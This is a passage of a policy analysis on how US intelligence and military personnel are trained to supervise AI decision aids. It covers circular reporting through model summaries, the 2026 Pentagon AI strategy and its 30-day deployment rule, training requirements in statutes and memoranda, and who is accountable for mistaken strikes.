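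The standard on alternatives requires analysts to identify and assess other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have a high impact. A model can usefully list five in seconds, but the analyst still has to assess them. The directive also calls for indicators that would change the likelihood of each alternative. An analyst could therefore reject any alternative that comes without something a collector could look for, such as fuel lorries arriving at a particular base.

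ODNI and the agencies already review samples of reports against these standards, and agency heads must ensure that analysts receive training in them every year. An agency could also record which reports a language model drafted and compare their review results with those of other reports. But reviewers can judge clarity and sourcing much more easily than truth, so a fluent model's reports might be rated highly even when their conclusions are wrong.

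Researchers have also turned the standards into a scorecard, MAST, for rating decision aids. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024) uses MAST as a method for designing these aids and reports that the method is practical for building tools people can trust. A high rating can help an agency choose a tool, but the analyst still has to check each report, because a tool that displays its sources clearly can leave out a caveat.

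### One doubtful source that appears as three

In an invented example, a driver tells his handler that a missile brigade will move to a port on Friday. The handler's report adds that the driver heard this from a cousin and has been wrong twice before. A language model then summarises the day's reporting but leaves out the cousin and the driver's past errors.

| Document | What it is based on | What it says about the source |
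|---|---|---|
| Handler's report | The driver | Second-hand, wrong twice before |
| Model's summary | Handler's report | Nothing |
| Another agency's report | Model's summary | "Reporting indicates" |
| Military command's report | Model's summary | "A source with access" |

An analyst who searches for the brigade a week later finds the last three documents and writes that three reports agree. Suppose other evidence had put the chance of a move at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a reliable source would triple the odds. Three independent, reliable sources would raise them to 27 to 4, which is 87%, or "very likely" in the directive's terms. But all three documents come from one source with a poor record, and his word might multiply the odds by only 1.5. That would make them 1.5 to 4, which is 27%, or "unlikely".

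Circular reporting occurs when analysts mistake repetitions of a single source for independent confirmation. Analysts were doing this long before language models existed, but a model makes it harder to spot because it rewords what it summarises, so a search for copied sentences finds nothing. A model can also send the same summary to hundreds of people at once.

As in the operators' course, the analyst traces each report to its origin and counts the origins. Here all three reports lead to the driver. The analyst then compares the description of the source at each step with the original. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already requires analysts to derive descriptions of intelligence sources from the source documents, and to flag and explain any substantial change. The staff officer broke this rule by writing "a source with access" without opening the handler's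 report.

Sometimes the analyst isn't cleared to see the original report. Agencies also disguise their sources, so "a driver" in one report and "a transport worker" in another may be the same man. The analyst then has to ask the agencies whether their sources overlap and, until they answer, treat the reports as coming from one source.

To train analysts to trace claims to their origins, an instructor can give them a dozen reports and 30 minutes to draw the path from each claim to its source. One claim should rest on three separate people, and another on one person whom three reports describe differently. A third should have lost its caveat in a summary. The instructor counts it as an error when an analyst treats one source as several or several sources as one. Two independent witnesses who saw the same convoy may describe it in nearly the same words.

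The exercise gives feedback within the hour, even though nobody may ever learn what a real brigade intended. The false intelligence reports should stay on a closed training system because other people may copy them before anyone can recall them. An agency can withdraw a fake target nomination as soon as the analyst answers.

### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills

The agencies' AI-specific rules have been unsettled since the June 2026 memorandum, which almost certainly ended the 2024 framework and its requirement that reports based solely on AI output carry a warning. Directive 203 does not depend on either document.

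Congress may add to it through the annual intelligence authorisation act. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes measures in the bill on transparency and accountability when agencies use AI, including in decisions that could be lethal.

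The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a different version on 20 July. It would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026) and, according to ExecutiveGov, significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations.

Committee approval doesn't make either version law. Congress put the fiscal 2026 intelligence act inside that year's defence authorisation act, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records. If Congress does so again, these provisions will depend on the defence bill, and the two chambers had not agreed on that bill by mid-November.

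Spending more on models for intelligence collection will give analysts more material to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies will also spend more on checking, because most of the budget is in a classified annex. The proposed chief AI officer could at least require every agency's summarising tool to attach the original report's number and caveats to each claim, which no single agency can do.

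## Policy choices about training and reliance

How well people supervise decision aids depends only partly on crews and commanders. Senior officials and legislators decide how many people get an aid, how soon they get new versions, who must train the users, and what happens to someone who approves a wrong target.

### Whether training can stand in for limits on use

Training has advantages over restrictions. A restriction stops good uses along with bad ones and goes out of date when the software changes, whereas a trained operator can judge a use that nobody foresaw. Strict limits can also push people towards unsupervised tools. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, recalls that Ukrainian soldiers turned to WhatsApp and Telegram because they were convenient. By September 2024 the Ukrainian government had banned Telegram on official devices, warning that Russia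 could use it to track troops. Staff who can't get an approved chatbot may well use a public one, with nobody training them or logging what they do.

Officials rarely spell out the case for relying on training alone, but it would have to run roughly like this:

1. Training can teach operators to catch an aid's errors.
2. Operators will have the time and information to catch them.
3. Therefore wide use of the aid is safe.

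The Berlin experiments suggest that training helps. But the argument holds only if operators catch enough errors, and how many is enough differs between a drone flight and a strike. The training also has to reach everyone who uses the aid. Giving all of Maven's 100,000 users the 30-hour examination for strikes would take 3 million hours, or 375,000 working days. No armed force will devote that much time to it. It wouldn't have to if it allowed only a few thousand of those users to work on strikes, but that rule would itself be a limit on use.

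Headquarters decides how many targets arrive in an hour and whether a second sensor is available, so even a well-trained analyst may get only two minutes per case. An army can guarantee enough time only by capping the number of cases, which is another limit. The argument that training makes such limits unnecessary therefore works only if the army already has them.

Better operator training doesn't by itself justify wider use of an aid, because wider use multiplies whatever errors remain. If an aid makes N recommendations a day, a share e of them are wrong, and operators accept a share w of the wrong ones, then operators accept N × e × w wrong recommendations a day. With 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong and a wrongful acceptance rate of 10%, that is five a day. A course that halves the acceptance rate reduces this to 2.5. If headquarters then triples its use of the aid because of the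 course, the number rises to 7.5 a day, more than before the course.

Limits don't make training unnecessary either. A ban on using a model for strikes doesn't help a supply officer who believes a wrong stock figure. Besides rules on review and accountability, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these aids fail. A government could start with a narrow use, measure the wrongful acceptance rate there, and widen the use as far as that rate allows. This takes time, and under current policy the American government is very reluctant to take it.

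### Speed against assurance

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He describes military AI as a race and wants an "AI-first" force. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents that support decisions from campaign planning to strikes.

The strategy is best known for its 30-day rule. Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to set up a schedule with suppliers that makes it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their release, and he makes this a main criterion for buying models. Critics describe the rule as a duty to adopt new models within that time, but the text is a little narrower and does not order any particular unit to switch. A headquarters could therefore keep an older version for strikes while its operators qualify on the new one,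 though it would have to justify this to Hegseth, who writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. His instruction to eliminate "blockers to" testing and certification could mean removing whatever delays the testing, or removing the testing requirements themselves. The second reading is more likely, because the same sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as treating such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". If a scheme for qualifying operators exists only in Pentagon policy, the board can presumably waive it.

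These choices rest on Hegseth's judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk. In AI research, the word means that a model pursues what its developers or users intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices.

There is a good case for fielding machine-learning systems quickly. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao notes that American naval forces defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies this year. A crew that waits a year for a better classifier has to face missiles with the worse one in the meantime. Some faults also appear only when people use the software. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that even the best vision models were no help to analysts who had to move between eight disconnected screens. A laboratory test of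 the model would not have found that problem. Maven's developers sent engineers to sit with the analysts and study how they worked.

In July the Navy published its own strategy, which also covers the Marine Corps. According to The Decoder, it repeats the judgment about imperfect alignment and calls for running language models on warships, even when an enemy has jammed their communications. The same article mentions a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the Navy is to have an AI War Council by the end of December 2026 to approve in advance wartime changes to rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. By then it also needs a plan for doubling its qualified data and AI engineers by September 2029. In *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize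 Data* (2026), the U.S. Navy promises to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level".

It is sensible to decide in peacetime what will change in war, so that nobody has to work it out during an attack. The council could use the same meetings to decide what will not change, such as a second check on any building. It is also reasonable to let a ship's captain judge the risk when the ship can't call home, but the captain then decides both how badly the ship needs the aid and whether the aid is safe enough. More engineers will help the Navy build and repair models, but they are mostly not the people who will accept or reject the models' recommendations.

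The Navy's choice of measure is more worrying. GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO* says the Navy's primary measure is "mean time to effect", the time it takes to turn new data into a result on the battlefield. An analyst who spends ten minutes establishing that a supposed tank is a tractor produces no effect. Approving the tractor as a target in one minute would improve the average, unless the Navy counts only correct effects. The Navy could fix this by reporting the wrongful acceptance rate alongside the time.

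Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry, writing in War on the Rocks, call the removal of the old barriers long overdue. But they object that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight in May, without a matching increase in staff, lawyers or facilities for evaluation. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects and has not said where they stand. As evidence that the models need evaluating, Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Their better argument is that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails.

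Kane and Chaudhry overstate their case against the presidential memorandum of June 2026. They write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month and names no office responsible for assurance. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no 30-day deadline, though it provides for a classified annex. It also gives the Defense Secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry are right about the money, because the AI testing range that the memorandum proposes depends on funding from Congress.

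A more accurate model can give worse results at first because operators don't yet know its mistakes. Suppose the old model is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, and operators who know it well accept 10% of the wrong ones, so 0.5% of all recommendations are errors that get through. The new model is wrong in only 4%, but operators accept 20% of its errors, so 0.8% get through. If operators accept twice the share of errors after a switch, the switch helps immediately only if the new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one. Operators who work on strikes would also have to requalify for each new version.

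Whether switching quickly to a new model is worth it depends on the use, but Hegseth applies the same judgment to a crew under missile attack and to planners who have spent years on a list of fixed sites. A month with the old model could be fatal for the crew but would do the planners very little harm.

The strategy leaves room for a compromise. The Pentagon could put a new model on its networks within 30 days for searching, drafting and practice, but allow it in strike planning only once operators had qualified on it. However, the strategy's incentives discourage this. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and what it contributes to missions. Budget officials will also review exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI, so a headquarters that practises with its decision aid switched off may have to justify the exercise's funding.

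### Who must ensure the training

Provision G of the 2023 Political Declaration is the best worded of the rules. Under it, states should train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use to understand what a system can and can't do, judge when to use it and guard against automation bias. The provision is right to include those who approve, because a commander who never touches the software can still order a strike based on its output. But the declaration isn't binding, and nobody inspects the training.

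The American *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* was stricter. For high-impact uses, agencies had to "train and assess" operators on the particular product, including its expected failures. The framework also called for training for supervisors, people who only read the output, and officials who decide whether to deploy a system. The assessment requirement was valuable because agencies can meet a duty to train just by recording attendance. However, the chief AI officer could waive the duty, and it presumably ended with the rest of the framework in June.

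In its place, the memorandum gave the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff that covers the capabilities and limitations of current models. The public text doesn't mention automation bias or require any test of what people have learned.

Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) requires training for all military and civilian staff, but only on the cybersecurity problems that AI creates. It gave the Pentagon a year to add these to its compulsory cybersecurity course. A sailor could learn from that course how an enemy might tamper with a model without learning how to recognize errors in a model that no one has tampered with.

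*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) is more ambitious but covers models rather than operators. A team led by the Pentagon's AI chief has until 1 June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing models, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system must have at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a targeting tool with 40 users would not, even though each of its errors could be just as deadly. The act's provisions for intelligence agencies also concern systems. Lawfare reports that each agency must track how effective, safe and lawful its AI is, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists testing standards for common uses.

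| Rule | What it requires on training | Binding? | Funding | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, provision G | Train users and approvers | No | Up to each state | Nobody |
| US framework, 2024 | Train and assess operators of high-impact systems | Yes, but open to waivers and presumably ended in June 2026 | No separate funds | The agencies' own oversight officials |
| US memorandum, June 2026 | A curriculum for relevant staff | Yes, within the government | If Congress provides it | No check in the public text |
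| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1515 | Teach AI's cybersecurity problems | Yes, by statute | None in the section | No check in the section |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Nothing; it covers models | Yes, by statute | None in the section | Congress, through briefings |

Allied rules are no firmer. Britain's principles for military AI, which JSP 936 puts into practice, require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, but the Ministry of Defence decides what is appropriate. Kreps reports that officials within NATO acknowledge that member states apply different confidence thresholds, so two allies may interpret the same data differently. She suggests giving several units identical inputs during exercises and comparing what they do. That would be a simple way to find out whether operators trained in different countries make the same decisions. She also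 suggests common thresholds that could allow immediate action on a high-confidence identification. That would be dangerous unless the allies had first checked the confidence scores against outcomes.

The services can fairly argue that they should control training because they know the jobs and Congress can't rewrite a syllabus every time a supplier releases a model. Compulsory courses also tend to become something people click through once a year. The case for a statute is that the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it, while a duty that rests on a president's policy can disappear quickly, as the 2024 framework shows. Congress could require a result and let the services design their own courses. Someone outside each unit would have to measure how many wrong recommendations its operators accept.

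Testing operators may not require a new law. Section 1533 lets the team add other elements it considers appropriate, so it could write a test into the framework before June 2027. If the Pentagon resisted, Congress could restrict money for new targeting accounts until the Pentagon reported how well existing users catch errors. Section 1509 of the same act similarly restricts money for a project to link the services' command systems until the Pentagon produces a framework for measuring the project's progress.

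### Who answers for an error

After a mistaken strike, an investigator could blame the operator who accepted the system's recommendation, the commander who approved it, the officials who bought the system or the company that developed it.

The argument for blaming the operator is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The Pentagon already takes this approach to software. Rules in force since September make developers fully accountable for code they produce with AI and require them to treat it as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That is fair to programmers because they can test the code before anyone depends on it, but an analyst can't test a target nomination that way before someone acts on it.

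An operator who had no real chance to catch an error is only a convenient person to punish. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Investigators should therefore ask what the operator would have needed to catch the error, and who could have supplied it.

| What the operator lacked | Who usually controlled it |
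|---|---|
| Time to check | The commander who set the pace |
| A source other than the aid | The headquarters that assigned the task |
| Training on this version's errors | The service, or the official who waived the training |
| Knowledge of a defect | The developer if it knew, otherwise the buyer who didn't test |
| Freedom to reject without penalty | The commander |

On this test, most of the responsibility for the Patriot crew shooting down the Tornado lies with the people who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment and those who set the computer's criteria.

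Even an operator who has everything the job requires will sometimes be wrong. An analyst who qualifies at the examination's strictest standard may still accept 2% of wrong recommendations. If the analyst reviews 40 recommendations a shift and 5% are wrong, the analyst will see two wrong ones each shift and accept one about every 25 shifts. The service accepted that rate when it qualified the analyst, so it can't fairly treat a single error as misconduct, but it can ask whether the analyst did the check. An analyst who approves a target in three seconds without opening the second source has failed at the job, even if the recommendation was correct.

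Rosen and Anderson-Samways would name one accountable person for each engagement. Commanders are the natural choice because they control the pace and can refuse to use the aid. International law already holds them responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. But a strike based on an honest mistake is often not a crime, which leaves only administrative penalties. The US military disciplined 16 people over the hospital strike in Kunduz and charged none of them. The June memorandum adds little because it keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance and privacy, not for choosing the right target.

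The officials who buy these systems are the easiest to overlook when a strike is investigated, because they made their decisions months earlier. An official who skips a test to save time accepts a risk for other people, who may never hear of it. The 2024 framework at least required departments to publish how many waivers they had granted, but Hegseth's strategy sets no such requirement for the Barrier Removal Board. If every waiver included the approving official's name and reason, an investigator could find out who had decided that an untested model was good enough to use.

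The developer knows most about the model's training and weaknesses, which is the best reason to hold it responsible. But it doesn't control the military's data or how staff use the product, as Palantir pointed out after Minab. American law also protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It isn't clear how this would apply to a learned model, since nobody can specify its mistakes in advance. The duty to warn would still work well, and a contract could require the supplier to disclose every known weakness with each new version and hold it responsible for any it concealed.

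### Records that would let policy learn

Operators who expect punishment for every mistake will hide the ones they can. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report unintentional violations confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a penalty. Operators of decision aids need a similar system, run by people outside their chain of command. The 2024 framework directed agencies to document incidents and lessons learned, and the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would set up a repository of failures and near misses.

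A report is useful only if an investigator can reconstruct what the operator saw. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. The Pentagon already requires teams that use AI to write software to record the models and versions they used, so it would have little reason to object to the same requirement for targeting.

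Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. A unit can estimate how many others there were by seeding known errors among the system's recommendations and logging which recommendations the crew rejects. Someone must then review the rejected recommendations, because some will have been right. Suppose a crew catches 90% of the seeded errors, and the review confirms that 45 of the real recommendations it rejected were wrong. If the crew catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 50 in total, and about five got through. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones.

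Armed forces have a good reason not to publish all of this. A list of the decoys that fool American analysts would be very useful to anyone who builds decoys. The services could give legislators the details in secret and publish only the number of operators tested, the share who passed, and the average rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection. An enemy would learn little from those figures, but the services could use them to compare courses, and Congress could see whether operators were getting better or worse as new models arrived.
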